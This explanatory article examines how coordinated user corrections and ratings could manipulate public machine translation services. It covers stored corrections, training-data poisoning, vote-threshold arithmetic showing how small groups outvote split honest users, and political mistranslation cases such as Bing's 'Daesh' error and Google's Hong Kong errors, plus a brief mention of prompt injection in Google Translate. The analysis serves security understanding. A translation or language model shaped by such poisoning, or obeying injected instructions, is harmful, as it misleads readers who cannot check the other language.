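# Whether User Corrections Can Manipulate a Machine Translation Service, and What Manual Review Prevents

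## What user corrections are and where they can go

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and DeepL offer it free online, and all three have at some point asked users to help improve the translations. A user who sees a bad translation can type a better one, and can often mark the translation as good or poor. A *correction* is an alternative translation that a user submits for a particular source text. A *rating* is a user's judgement of a translation, or a vote for one of several alternatives.

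Translation services have invited corrections almost since they began. Google announced a feature for suggesting better translations in March 2007 and told contributors that it used their suggestions to improve its translations, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Translate Asks You to "Suggest a Better Translation"* (2007). According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, the service has more than 1 billion users a month and supports almost 250 languages, and around 1 trillion words a month pass through Translate and the translation features of Google's other products. Anyone who wants a name or slogan translated differently has a reason to submit corrections, alone or with friends. Whether that can work depends mostly on what the company does with the corrections it receives.

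### How a system arrives at a translation

Translation systems learn largely from *parallel data*, pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, such as matching sentences from the English and German versions of a manual. *Better translations with user collaboration* (Wendt, 2010) lists Microsoft's sources at the time: its own manuals, dictionaries and phrasebooks, government data, licensed collections, web pages that software had matched sentence by sentence, and edits that users had submitted.

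A statistical system, the kind Google launched in 2006, lines up the words within each such pair, counts which phrases go together, and turns the counts into tables of probabilities. A second component, the language model, is trained on text in the target language alone and scores how natural a candidate sentence sounds. The decoder then searches for the output with the highest weighted total, λ₁ log p₁ + λ₂ log p₂ + …, where each p is the probability from one component and each λ is that component's weight. Outsiders could influence the output through the phrase counts. Suppose the English word "bank" is paired with the German *Bank* (the financial kind) in 900 pairs and with *Ufer* (the side of a river) in 100. The phrase table then gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Leaving the other components aside, 801 extra pairs with *Ufer* would make it the more probable translation.

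Google moved to neural networks in 2016. A neural system converts the source sentence x into numbers and writes the translation piece by piece, choosing each piece yₜ according to a probability p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) that depends on the source and on everything it has written so far. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the human translations in the parallel data become likely outputs. The system has no table that a person could read. Extra pairs with *Ufer* still push it towards *Ufer*, but nobody can work out the effect by counting, and it may extend to neighbouring words and contexts.

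Large language models, such as Google's Gemini, are neural networks built for more than translation. Their developers train them to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text in many languages, and then to follow instructions such as "translate this". Parallel sentences make up only a small part of the training data. These models can also adapt their output to material supplied at the time of translation, such as earlier translations of similar sentences, without retraining.

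### Four destinations for one correction

For example, a user enters "The bank was steep" and gets back *Die Bank war steil*, which uses the word for a financial institution instead of a riverbank. She changes the translation to *Das Ufer war steil* and submits the correction.

The service may save her sentence in a database and return it instead of the model's own output whenever the same source text comes in again. This is a *stored correction*, and without safeguards it can reach another user within seconds. Under Microsoft's 2010 design, according to Wendt, an edit could "appear as a suggestion elsewhere, immediately". In 2014, Google told contributors that their contribution would help to improve quality and "may be shown to users anonymously", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google Translate now makes it easier for you to edit and improve translations* (2014). Both companies have since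 closed those systems. Two common safeguards are an *acceptance threshold*, the number or weight of matching submissions at which a correction takes effect, and *manual review*, a check by a person on the service's side.

A stored correction applies only to text that matches its entry exactly, so somebody who types "The bank was steep and muddy" still gets the model's usual output. A correction to a long sentence therefore affects almost nobody, while a correction to a single word, a greeting or the name of a country could affect everyone who looks it up in that language pair. Language models allow near matches to count too. DeepL's paid feature Adaptive Translation, for example, finds the stored translations closest to a new sentence and gives them to the model as context. According to the September 2026 version of its *Privacy Policy* (2026), DeepL keeps this material inside the account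 of the customer who stored it and shares none of it with other customers. If a public store worked the same way, each correction would affect many more translations.

The company may instead add her sentence to the parallel data. Google (2014) described something like this when it said it planned to incorporate corrections and "over time learn your language a little better". The correction has no effect until the company trains and releases a new model. Microsoft retrained its statistical engine continuously in 2010, but the wait for a large neural model may be much longer. The model also learns from every other pair that contains the word, so a single correction will usually make little difference. If enough corrections do change the model, they have the widest reach of all, because the model applies what it has learned wherever the phrase occurs, including in sentences that no contributor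 typed. At the volume Yao gives, a phrase that occurs once in every hundred million words would still pass through Google's systems about 10,000 times a month, though that traffic is spread very unevenly over some 60,000 possible language pairs. The change is also harder to undo, because an engineer can quickly delete a stored correction, but removing a pair from the training data does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. An outsider who deliberately places examples in training data to change the resulting model is carrying out *data poisoning*, and the attacker's share of the data is the *poisoning rate*. Experiments are needed to find how low that rate can be for an attack to succeed.

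A third possibility is that the company ignores the wording of the correction and records only that the user replaced the translation, presumably because it was poor. Ratings provide the same kind of information more directly. In the FAQ for its former Translate Community, a website for volunteers, Google said it used ratings to choose between variants when the system could not determine which was better, and to find recurring faults. Votes that rank stored alternatives can take effect at once, while votes that guide a model's training wait for the next release. In either case, the votes affect only the translations that draw on that list or model. Ratings are limited as a tool for manipulation because a thousand "poor" votes may push a translation down, but they cannot supply the words that replace it unless those words are already among the candidates.

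A correction may also just stay in a log, where someone may count complaints per language but no other user ever sees a difference. This may have happened to many corrections. In Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute*, Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer who now heads the company ModelFront, contrasted translation with search, advertising and social feeds, and said that "so far, in translation, we've failed to use human feedback". He was speaking of the field, not describing what Google did with each submission. Google itself credited contributors with helping it to add languages and improvements. Both statements can be true, because volunteer translations are valuable for a language with hardly any parallel data, while correcting one English–Spanish sentence among millions adds very little.

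The same correction can go to more than one of these destinations. In the design Wendt describes, an edit could appear elsewhere immediately and then enter the next round of training. The user who submits it sees a thank-you message in any case and generally cannot tell which of these has happened.

### Who the attacker is

The relevant attacker is an outsider who cannot read the training data, alter the model or log in as an employee. He submits corrections and ratings through the same forms as everyone else, which makes those forms part of the *attack surface* (all the points at which an outsider's input can influence the system). He relies on *coordinated submissions*, many corrections or ratings sent together to obtain one result. These may come from many real people who share a cause, or from many *fake accounts* controlled by one party, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.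 Detecting fake accounts does not stop coordinated submissions from real people.

The attacker also has a narrow aim. In a *targeted attack*, he wants to change how one word or phrase is translated while everything else stays normal. He has no interest in changing other translations, and a model that got worse overall would probably fail the company's own tests before release. If it passed, users would complain. A single altered phrase can go unnoticed for longer because people mostly use a translation service when they cannot read one of the two languages.

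The number of submissions an attacker needs depends on how the service uses corrections. If it stores a correction after fifty matching submissions, fifty people are enough, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. If it uses corrections as training data, the number tends to grow with the amount of genuine text that contains his phrase, so a common word in a major language takes many submissions and an obscure name in a small language may take few. He does not know the threshold or whether corrections are stored or used for training, but he can always check how the service translates his phrase. He can soon learn whether to send more if corrections are stored, but with training data he may wait months for a change and cannot be sure that he caused it.

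Manipulation through user corrections involves a lasting change for other people, unlike prompt injection, which is the practice of putting instructions to a language model inside the text it is supposed to process. In February 2026, Android Authority reported in *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* that Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes answered questions in the input instead of translating them. This affects only the output for the text containing the question, and switching to Classic mode avoids it.

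### What the services accept today

In March 2024, Google turned off Contribute, its main channel for volunteer translations, saying its systems had improved enough to do without it (Google, 2024). Google Translate, the largest of these services, still collects both ratings and corrections from the public. On its help page *Submit Translate feedback*, Google describes a panel under the translated text in the desktop version, where users click "Rate this translation" and choose good or poor. Those who choose "poor" can give a reason (unintended meaning, awkward or incoherent, too formal or casual, wrong gender, inappropriate or offensive, or other) or skip the question. They can then click "Suggest an edit", type their own version and submit it. Google does not state on that page where an edit goes, and any of the four destinations would fit the description.

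Google also takes user input through Crowdsource, a programme in which volunteers do small tasks for its products. They translate phrases (Google, *Translate words & phrases*) or mark existing translations as right or wrong (Google, *Check translations*). The results help to improve Google Translate, Maps and other apps. The instructions still refer to the closed Translate Community, so they may be out of date in other respects too. Unlike in the feedback panel, Google chooses the phrases, so an attacker would have to wait for the one he wanted to come up.

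The model behind the panel has since changed. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) announced on 12 December 2025 that text translation would use Gemini, starting in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages. Most of the service's languages therefore stayed on older systems at first. The app's "Advanced" option covers text only in select languages, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for 'Advanced' or 'Fast' translations*. In September 2025, Google's paid service for developers used a conventional neural model by default and also offered a language model, according to Google's *Choose the right Cloud Translation* (2025). More recently, Google added a Gemini 3.5 model for live spoken translation to the app in June 2026 and began replacing it worldwide with a Gemini 4 version in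 December 2026, as Clubic reported in *Google Traduction traduit vos conversations plus vite avec Gemini 4*. None of these announcements explains what happens to a suggested edit.

Microsoft's position is less clear. *Translator for Bing help and FAQs* still tells users to click "Suggest an edit", type a correction and submit it. Again, it doesn't say where the correction goes. The link may not be there for everyone. In *Microsoft Translate*, a July 2024 thread on Microsoft's forum, minawassef78 (2024) could not find a feedback link on the Bing Translator page and asked how to report errors, but got no reply. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has planned a simpler form of feedback. In a discussion that Archesys started on Mozilla's ideas forum, a Mozilla employee wrote that users would be able to rate translations as good or bad.

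DeepL is the most explicit of the group. In the terms for its free services, DeepL (2024) reserves the right to use texts, their translations and users' corrections for a limited period to train and improve its neural networks. According to its *Privacy Policy*, DeepL does not train on paying customers' texts. In 2024 DeepL also told free users that it forwarded their corrections to its servers for checking. The January 2026 text omits this statement, and DeepL may have stopped checking corrections or only stopped mentioning it.

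## Corrections stored and shown to other users

A translation service can show one user's wording to another without changing its translation model. Google and Microsoft published descriptions of how this worked in systems they have since closed.

### From submission to display

When the user in the riverbank example submits *Das Ufer war steil*, her browser sends the source text, her wording and the language pair, usually with something that identifies her account or device. The service looks for an entry with the same source text and language pair. If somebody has already submitted the same wording, the service adds one to its count. Otherwise it adds her wording to a list of alternatives, and other users may be able to vote for it.

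The service then applies its acceptance rule, which may be a required number of matching submissions, a minimum rating or a moderator's approval. A wording that passes becomes the translation returned for that source text. When anyone later enters "The bank was steep", the software checks the stored corrections before it calls the model. A slide in Wendt's *Machine Translation at Microsoft* (2012) gives this order as "Match first" and "Translate if no match".

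When a request matches a stored correction, the service returns that correction without running the model. An attacker therefore only has to satisfy the rule for accepting corrections. Releasing a better model doesn't protect against bad entries or remove them. A bad entry stays until somebody deletes it or another wording outranks it.

### Google from 2007 to 2024

Google introduced its first feedback feature on its Chinese-language blog on 27 February 2007 (Google, 2007). A reader of a translated web page could hold the pointer over a passage, see the original and submit a better version. This worked only for the language pairs that Google's own team had built (English with Chinese, Arabic and Russian) and for conversion between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. Google said it would analyse submissions and use them to help with the next update of the system, rather than show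 them directly in its results. A group that wanted to change a translation would have had to get past that analysis and then wait for the update.

The policy had changed by 2014. In *Translate Community*, published on 25 July, Kelman (2014) announced a website where volunteers could write new translations and rate existing ones for the 80 languages Google then supported. Users of the main service could also click a pencil icon to contribute a translation. In the FAQ for the volunteers' site, Google said that its system sometimes lacked good translations for fairly simple words and phrases, and that it might show contributions to other users without naming the contributor. It advised volunteers to write the translation they would like to see in the result box. Stored translations work best for such simple words and phrases, because thousands of people type them in exactly the same form.

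By the end of 2015, volunteers had helped Google launch ten new languages. Niu (2015), in *Translate Community*, counted 50 million contributions over the past year from more than a million people, who spoke 117 languages between them. Niu also wrote that "almost 50% of the most common phrases" typed into Google Translate came from the volunteers' translations. This seems to mean that Google was returning volunteers' text for nearly half of those phrases, but the figure could also include phrases that the system translated differently after learning from contributions. Niu did not say how many phrases she counted as the most common, or how many volunteers had to agree on each.

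How many users a stored correction reaches depends on how unevenly requests are spread across phrases. Wendt estimated that the most-read 2.5% of articles on Microsoft's Czech support pages drew about half of all page views in 2009–10. That estimate is for articles, not phrases, but if phrase lookups are similarly uneven, a small store of common phrases could answer a large share of requests.

Google relied on volunteers to check each other. They could write new translations and validate existing ones, and the Crowdsource app, as Google describes it, also lets them flag offensive phrases. Google does not explain in these guides how many confirmations a translation needed. Shortly before Niu's post, Google offered a phone to each of the 50 "most active and accurate contributors" at an event for Indian languages, so it must have had some measure of accuracy. If that measure was agreement with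 other volunteers, which would be the easiest to compute, a group that submitted and confirmed the same false translations would have looked accurate.

Google later began showing readers that volunteers had approved a translation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Contains Verified Translation Label* (June 2023) showed a translation in Google's search results labeled "verified", with a note that Google Translate contributors had verified it. In its instructions, Google told contributors that their translation might appear with a badge if their review was "marked as correct", but did not say who did the marking. A badge makes a successful manipulation worse because readers who don't know the other language have few other ways to judge the translation.

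Google closed Contribute in 2024 because its systems had improved, and acknowledged at the time that speakers had often made helpful suggestions where Translate got something wrong. It did not mention manipulation or say what would happen to the translations it had already accepted.

### Microsoft's shared store

Microsoft's *Collaborative Translations* (2010) announced the Collaborative Translations Framework that March as a free addition to the company's translation software for developers and website owners. A site owner placed a small panel, or widget, on a page so that visitors could read the page in their own language and suggest better wordings.

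The framework added two commands to the interface that other programs used to access the service. AddTranslation submitted an edit or a vote, and GetTranslations returned the list of alternatives for a given text. The ordinary Translate command still returned a single translation, which could be an edit instead of the machine's output. Wendt wrote that the votes of "designated and authenticated humans" could raise an edit in the ranking until Translate used it. Ratings and approvals were private to the user or company that submitted them, but the edit itself could be suggested elsewhere. A stranger's wording could therefore appear immediately in the list of alternatives on another company's site, where only people who opened the list would see it. That company's own people had to approve the wording before it became the translation that every visitor saw.

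On the rating scale in Wendt's 2012 slides, 5 to 10 meant that an entry was approved, 1 to 4 that it was still waiting, and −10 to −1 that somebody had rejected it. Machine output usually counted as a 5, according to Okapi Framework's *Microsoft Batch Submission Step*, a manual page for a set of free translation tools that connected to Microsoft's service. Temboo, which offered developers ready-made connections to services like this one, published a sample reply to a request for Spanish versions of "hello world". The service returned *Hola mundo* with a rating of 5, followed by what seems to be a user's entry, beginning "¡ Hello", with a rating of 0. Any developer could retrieve the second entry from the store, but its rating kept it below the machine's translation.

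Visitors to a web page saw a friendlier version of the same list. *The Impact of Crowdsourcing Post-editing with the Collaborative Translation Framework* (Aikawa, Yamamoto and Isahara, 2012) shows a panel with the number of votes beside each alternative. Users could vote, edit somebody else's wording or report spam. In June 2011, Microsoft gave site owners roles for trusted translators and moderators and a page for approving or hiding many edits at once (*Announcement*, 2011). According to Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)*, a description still online in 2017, the site's "content administrators" make the final decision.

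That description also presents it as an advantage that voters need not know the original language. Any English speaker can correct the grammar in its example, "I are very happy today". But a voter who knows only English cannot tell whether the Arabic original meant "happy" or "angry", and so has no reason to reject a false translation written in good English.

The sources disagree about whether one customer's rating could affect other users' translations. Okapi's manual warned users to choose the rating of a submission carefully because it might affect the top result "for everyone". It added that they could not remove a submitted translation, only resubmit it with a low rating to push it down. If the warning was right, a single registered developer could have promoted his own wording with one high rating, without help from other users. Wendt's account of private ratings contradicts the warning,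 and so, to some extent, does Microsoft's *Reminder* (2017), which told customers moving to a new type of account that they would lose access to their collected corrections unless they transferred them. Okapi's developers may have been cautious about a system they could see only from outside. They reported no case of anyone using a rating in this way.

Microsoft switched off AddTranslation on 31 January 2018. It presented the change as a move to a better tool, the Translator Hub, where customers could build their own translation systems, update translations in batches instead of phrase by phrase, and choose explicitly whether Microsoft could use those translations to improve its general service. In a notice that Okapi Framework's *Microsoft MT* passed on to its users, Microsoft gave a different reason, compliance with an EU privacy regulation. The two reasons are compatible. A shared store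 keeps text that people have typed and may show it to strangers, which is hard to reconcile with strict privacy rules. In the same month, Microsoft also stopped recording the text that subscribers to its translation interface sent for translation (Microsoft, 2018). Microsoft did not mention manipulation in either announcement.

After submissions closed, GetTranslations and Translate would still return content submitted earlier, according to the notice that Okapi relayed. Okapi Framework's *Microsoft Translator Connector* says that version 3 of Microsoft's interface dropped the store of corrections and that Microsoft retired version 2 on 30 April 2019. But a week before that date, Microsoft's *Translator Text API version 2 will continue to be available* (2019) announced that version 2 would stay in service alongside version 3. An entry added in 2012 may therefore have remained in use for more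 than a year after the framework ended.

### "Daesh" and "Saudi Arabia"

The best-known case in which people suspected a stored correction began on 25 August 2016, when Twitter users in Saudi Arabia posted pictures showing that Microsoft's search engine Bing translated *Daesh*, the Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". They called for a boycott under a hashtag that accused Microsoft of insulting the country, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*. The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* reports that representatives of the Saudi monarchy joined the call.

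A Microsoft spokesperson said the company fixed the translation within hours of spotting it that Thursday morning, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft's Bing got in trouble after it translated the Arabic word*. On Friday Mamdouh Najjar, Microsoft's vice president and national technology officer in Saudi Arabia, apologised on Twitter for an unintentional error. Digital Journal reported that the company also apologised to Saudi officials and took steps to prevent a repeat.

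Najjar told Huffington Post Arabi that suggestions from the public may have caused the error. He said Bing's translator accepted such suggestions, and a translation became the preferred one if a large number of people, usually more than 1,000, suggested it. He was more careful on Twitter, where he wrote that the fix was in place, but that the error could have had many causes and Microsoft was still investigating.

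The Independent dropped Najjar's caution and reported that the error "was due to" crowdsourced translations. Middle East Eye's *Microsoft slammed for translating 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* used the phrase "could be caused", and Gizmodo's *Bing's Translator Accidentally Confuses ISIS and Saudi Arabia* said the service "may opt" for a translation that 1,000 people have suggested. Digital Journal called the cause uncertain and added that Najjar thought users might have manipulated the service. These articles all rely on the same interview, so together they are no stronger evidence than the interview alone. Najjar's account is a senior employee's probable explanation, not a published finding, and the spokesperson's statement mentioned only an error in "the automated translation".

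The account is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the framework. In Wendt's 2010 paper, only people whom a customer has designated and whose identity the service has checked can vote to promote an edit, so a thousand strangers could not have done it. Microsoft may have changed the rule by 2016, or used a looser one on Bing's public page, which had no site owner to designate voters. Najjar may have been simplifying. The suggestions may also have taken effect through training, since Microsoft continuously retrained its statistical engine and fed users' edits back into it. *Daesh* was a fairly new word in 2016, so a thousand extra translation pairs could have outweighed the genuine ones. In that case, 1,000 would be a rough guess at how many suggestions it took, and there need not have been a fixed threshold.

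Users may also have had nothing to do with the mistake. A statistical system learns from texts in which the two names often appear close together, and it can attach the wrong one to *Daesh* if it misaligns the words. Google gave a similar explanation for an offensive Ukrainian–Russian translation in January of that year. Translating a sentence such as "Daesh attacked the town" would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Microsoft's store needed an exact match, so a stored correction would have changed *Daesh* only when it was entered on its own, while a fault in the engine would probably have appeared in sentences too. The news reports mention only the single word. The quick repair fits a stored entry, which takes moments to delete, though engineers can also override one word by hand. User suggestions remain a reasonable guess, since the mistake was a political insult confined to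 one much-discussed word. The threshold of 1,000 is less certain, because only Najjar mentioned it.

### How a minority wins a plain vote

If a service did promote the wording with the most submissions, as Najjar described, a majority of honest users would not protect it.

Suppose a translation service renders the English phrase "I'm on my way" badly in German, and 3,000 honest users submit corrections. German has several good ways to say it, so 750 of them write *Ich bin unterwegs*, 620 write *Bin unterwegs*, 540 write *Ich bin auf dem Weg*, 480 write *Ich bin schon unterwegs*, 350 write *Bin auf dem Weg* and 260 write *Ich komme schon*. A group of 1,000 people then submits an advertising slogan, typed identically each time. The service returns the slogan because it has 1,000 votes and the most common honest wording has 750, even though three quarters of the voters submitted an acceptable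 translation.

In general, let H be the number of honest users and s the share of them who choose the most popular correct wording. A group of A people wins if A > sH. Here s is 0.25, so 751 people would have been enough, about 20% of everyone who voted. If all the honest users had agreed on one wording, the group would have needed 3,001. The group's share of the total vote must exceed s/(1 + s), which is half when honest users all agree and about 9% when only one in ten of them chooses the most popular correct wording. People can disagree even about a single name, as English newspapers have done in calling the same organisation Daesh, ISIS, ISIL, IS and Islamic State.

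An acceptance threshold adds a second condition, A ≥ T, where T is the number of matching submissions the service requires. Setting T high doesn't protect the service in this example, because at T = 1,000 the slogan qualifies and no honest wording ever does. If the honest corrections arrive at ten a day, *Ich bin unterwegs* receives two and a half a day and would need 400 days to reach 1,000, while the group can submit that many in an evening.

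A further problem, which would apply to *Daesh*, is that hardly anyone has a reason to submit a correction while a word is translated correctly. H is then close to zero, and the group has only the threshold to beat. Honest users start to object once the false translation appears, and by then they have to overtake 1,000 votes. If they divide as in the example, it takes just over 4,000 of them to put one correct wording ahead. In 2016, the people who noticed complained on Twitter, and Microsoft made the change itself.

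A service can design its forms to reduce vote splitting. Aikawa and colleagues show vote counts beside each alternative, which encourages users to vote for a good wording that is already there instead of typing a slightly different one. However, a coordinated group can use the same counts to see exactly how many more votes it needs. A service can also let people vote for every wording they find acceptable. If all 3,000 honest users did that, each of the six German versions would have up to 3,000 votes and the slogan would still have 1,000. This helps only if honest users vote on phrases that already have a correct translation, and it gives no protection when the group outnumbers them. Services can also give some people's votes more weight than others'.

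### When the numbers favour the attacker

The group needs enough people to satisfy both conditions, so its minimum size is the larger of T and sH + 1. If each account takes an amount c of money or effort, the attack takes c times that size. Lowering c or the minimum size reduces the total.

Rare phrases have few honest votes, so H is small. They also have few readers, so a group usually gains little by capturing one. The exception is a phrase that becomes common later, such as the name of a politician still unknown abroad or of a village where a battle is about to take place. A stored entry does not expire by itself, so a group can add one while the phrase is rare and wait for more people to look it up.

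In small languages, almost every phrase is rare in this sense. Slator reported that when Google closed Contribute, a volunteer for Fulfulde, a West African language with some 37 million speakers, told other users that the language had received 52,600 contributions in all. By Niu's figures, the average volunteer made somewhat fewer than 50 contributions a year. At about that rate, a thousand people could have nearly matched the Fulfulde total in a year.

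A threshold of 1,000 could not have worked for every language. If each accepted phrase had needed 1,000 matching submissions, the 52,600 contributions would have been enough for at most 52 phrases, even with perfect agreement. To benefit from Fulfulde volunteers, a service has to accept translations that only a handful of people have submitted, which lets an equally small group abuse the system. The company is also less likely to employ someone who can read the language and notice the abuse.

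Exact matching helps a coordinated group concentrate its votes, because its members can agree beforehand on one source text and one translation, down to the punctuation. Honest users type whatever they need, so some correct "I'm on my way", others "I am on my way", and others the same words with a full stop. If the service treats these as different texts, it splits the honest votes by source text as well as by German translation. Exact matching also limits the damage from each entry to one exact text, but an attacker targeting a slogan or the name of a country may need only one entry.

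On many services, accounts are the cheapest part of the attack. In the last years of Microsoft's framework, a developer could get credentials by registering an application under an ordinary Microsoft account. Requiring a phone number for each account may make it too expensive for one person to create 1,000 fake accounts, but it doesn't add that expense for a fan club whose 1,000 real members already have phones.

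These conditions rarely occur together for text that many people look up. When a common phrase in a major language is translated wrongly, many users submit honest corrections, and if its translation gets worse, someone soon notices. The most exposed entries are short texts that many people look up but nobody votes on, because the translation is already correct. *Daesh* in the summer of 2016 fits that description, as do most names of countries, parties and religions.

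### Stores that belong to one customer

Professional translators have long used a *translation memory*, a database of past translations that offers a match when the same or a similar sentence comes up again. Microsoft's slides described its framework as a "Collaborative TM", meaning a translation memory that many customers shared. Microsoft retired the Hub in April 2019 and moved its customers to Custom Translator, where they again build systems for their own use. The services that store corrections today, such as DeepL with its Adaptive Translation, keep each customer's material separate. Lara Translate has a command that adds a corrected sentence to a memory "in your Lara Translate account", according to Glama's *add_translation*, an entry in a directory of tools for AI assistants.

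An outsider cannot use any of these stores to change what the general public sees on a translation website, but he can still do damage if a customer lets him in, because one customer may have a very large audience. Wendt's 2010 paper describes two arrangements at Microsoft itself. Any support employee worldwide could edit a machine-translated help article and republish it immediately, and the software then applied the edit to every matching sentence in that article. On the company's website for programmers, any visitor could submit an edit, and edits from visitors who had proved reliable could be approved and shown to everyone immediately. A company that now invites visitors to correct its translated web pages and adds their corrections to its own translation memory faces the same voting problem with far fewer honest voters. Unlike a public service, however, it can usually find out who added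 an entry and remove everything that person submitted.

An adaptive service also applies the corrections in these private stores to similar sentences. If an employee enters a wrong product name once, the error may spread to many related sentences in the company's documents. The provider's other customers see no change unless the provider also uses stored corrections to train its general model. The Hub allowed this for customers who agreed to it, and a correction used this way would have reached the public through Microsoft's training data.

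## Political mistranslations blamed on user suggestions

After the *Daesh* error, a Microsoft executive named public suggestions as a possible cause. Google has never said anything similar about the political errors in Google Translate, although users have accused outsiders of planting several of them.

### "Mordor", January 2016

On 4 January 2016, Ukrainian media reported that Google Translate was producing insults to Russia when translating from Ukrainian into Russian. *Російська Федерація* ("Russian Federation") became "Mordor", the villain's realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the surname of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, became "sad little horse", according to RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'*. Ukrainian media also said that "Russians" became "occupiers", but RFE/RL could not reproduce this on 5 January. The errors lasted for at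 least most of a day.

RFE/RL could not tell whether someone had hacked the service or its software had malfunctioned. According to Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien's land of evil* (2016), Google's press office said the service worked automatically from patterns in hundreds of millions of documents. Lorenzetti's *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein's 'Mordor'* (2016) also reported Google's statement that the bug had entered the Ukrainian–Russian service automatically. Scroll.in, citing the BBC, added that users could suggest translations by hand and that some Ukrainians had used all three terms since Russia took over Crimea.

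The terms could therefore have reached Google through web pages or through people who typed them in as corrections. The word "automatically" doesn't rule out corrections, because a system that accepts them without a human check is also automatic. "Russian Federation" is a short, common phrase that could be stored as a correction. As with *Daesh*, the reports don't show how the service translated it in longer sentences.

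Earlier errors in the same language pair had favoured both sides. In November 2015, "All-Ukrainian" came out as "All-Russian". A few months earlier, "Revolution of Dignity", a Ukrainian name for the uprising that overthrew President Viktor Yanukovych, came out as "political crisis in Ukraine". If coordinated groups caused all of these errors, there must have been at least two with opposite aims. But a system trained on text from both countries could have made both kinds of error without any such groups.

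### Four errors in Chinese, 2019 to 2021

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China, users noticed that Google Translate changed "sad" to "happy" when translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese. The news agency AFP reported in Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that it got the wrong translation on the morning of Friday 14 June and a correct one an hour later. A user on Google's support forum thought the error had lasted about three hours. Mothership reported in *Google translation of "So sad to see Hong Kong become China"* (2019) that the correct translation appeared at around 11:30 a.m.

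Danny Sullivan, a Google official, wrote on Twitter that the company was "looking into why we had this translation", as Rappler reported. Google never published an answer. Its spokesman told AFP that Translate uses patterns from millions of existing translations, and that such systems can make "unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive". Lin (2019) received an almost identical reply, which a Google employee had recommended, in the support forum thread *Is Google a mouth piece for China?* Another user then asked whether the sentence had always been mistranslated and whether somebody outside Google had caused the error. A fellow user replied that Google doesn't disclose such details.

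People blamed different parties. A volunteer on the forum, who did not read Chinese, guessed that malicious users had abused Google's crowdsourcing features. One Twitter user suggested that hackers had broken in, according to VICE's *Hong Kong's Social Media Users Are Calling Google Out*. US Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive that the company might have been negligent and that Beijing would try to manipulate its products, but he offered no evidence that Beijing had done so here (Office of Senator Hawley, *Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation "Mistake"*, 2019). Google repeated its earlier statement in response, according to The Hill's *Google under fire for mistranslating Chinese amid Hong Kong protests*. In a July letter to Google, the Office of Senator Rubio (2019) put the "mis" of "mistranslated" in quotation marks, implying that Google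 had done it on purpose.

In August 2020, a Twitter user posted screenshots in which Google Translate turned "Down with the Communists" into 与共产党共处, "Live with the Communist Party". Taiwan News (2020) tried "Down with the Communist Bandits" and got a similar result, but the slogan was translated correctly from Chinese into English. Most of the roughly 60 commenters blamed Google's reliance on volunteers' suggestions. Taiwan News called a targeted campaign "conceivable" because China has, by one estimate, 50,000 to 100,000 people doing political work online. It reported no response from Google and no fix, so how long the error lasted is unknown.

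In January 2021, Google Translate rendered "China breaks promise" as 中国信守诺言, "China keeps its promise". *Google Translate Sabotage, part 2* (2021), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued that such a political error in an easy sentence must be sabotage, and noted that the Chinese company Baidu's translator got it right. Google soon corrected the exact phrase, but readers still got the reversal from similar sentences on 17 and 18 January. Late on the 18th, one reader wrote that the problem seemed to be gone. The blog quoted no statement from Google.

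The fourth error was offensive to the Chinese Communist Party. On the evening of 26 November 2021, users found that Google translated "AIDS" as "CPC Central Committee", "AIDS virus" as "CPC virus" and "AIDS patient" as "Wuhan resident". *Google's inappropriate translation sparks online outrage in China* (sunnylin01, 2021) is a repost of a report on the case from the state-run newspaper Global Times. A provincial branch of the Communist Youth League posted screenshots at about 7 p.m. and announced at about 10:30 p.m. that Google had fixed the problem. Google again blamed patterns in existing translations. Chinese users demanded an apology, but the report quotes nobody who blamed user suggestions.

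According to that report, users got "CPC Central Committee" by typing the Chinese word for AIDS while the service was set to translate from English. Hardly anyone does this, so the model would have had few good examples to learn from, and a group submitting a false correction would have had almost no other suggestions to compete with.

### Similar cases since 2025

In spring 2025, Google Translate produced another set of alarming sentences in Chinese, including one saying that the Chinese people were in danger of being killed. The OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations* (2025) collects Taiwanese headlines about the case, with AI-written summaries. According to one headline, the input was the Chinese for "Do you need help?", and according to another, the error occurred in translation from French. If both are right, users had again typed Chinese into a box set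 to another language, in this case French. Another headline raises the question of whether a Chinese engineer was calling for help, which would make this the work of an insider. According to one AI summary, the problem has been fixed.

In January 2026, Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, mistranslated a thank-you message from India's prime minister to the president of the Maldives. The message was in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. Grok's translation referred to "anti-India campaigns", according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM Modi Reply to Maldives President* (2026). X soon showed a correct translation. The report treats the mistake as an ordinary AI error, although it was at least as political as the one about Hong Kong.

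Some campaigners openly pressured Google. Asia Economy's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?* reports that Seo Kyungduk, a professor in Seoul, protested against two of Google's translations in April 2026. He objected that Google translated Dokdo, the Korean name for islands that Japan also claims, into Japanese as Takeshima, and *kimchi* into Chinese as *paocai*, a different dish. Seo had also campaigned about Google's English translation of "cabbage for kimchi", and Google removed the word "Chinese" from it in 2022, according to Kim's *Google Removes 'Chinese' from English Translation of 'Cabbage for Kimchi'*.

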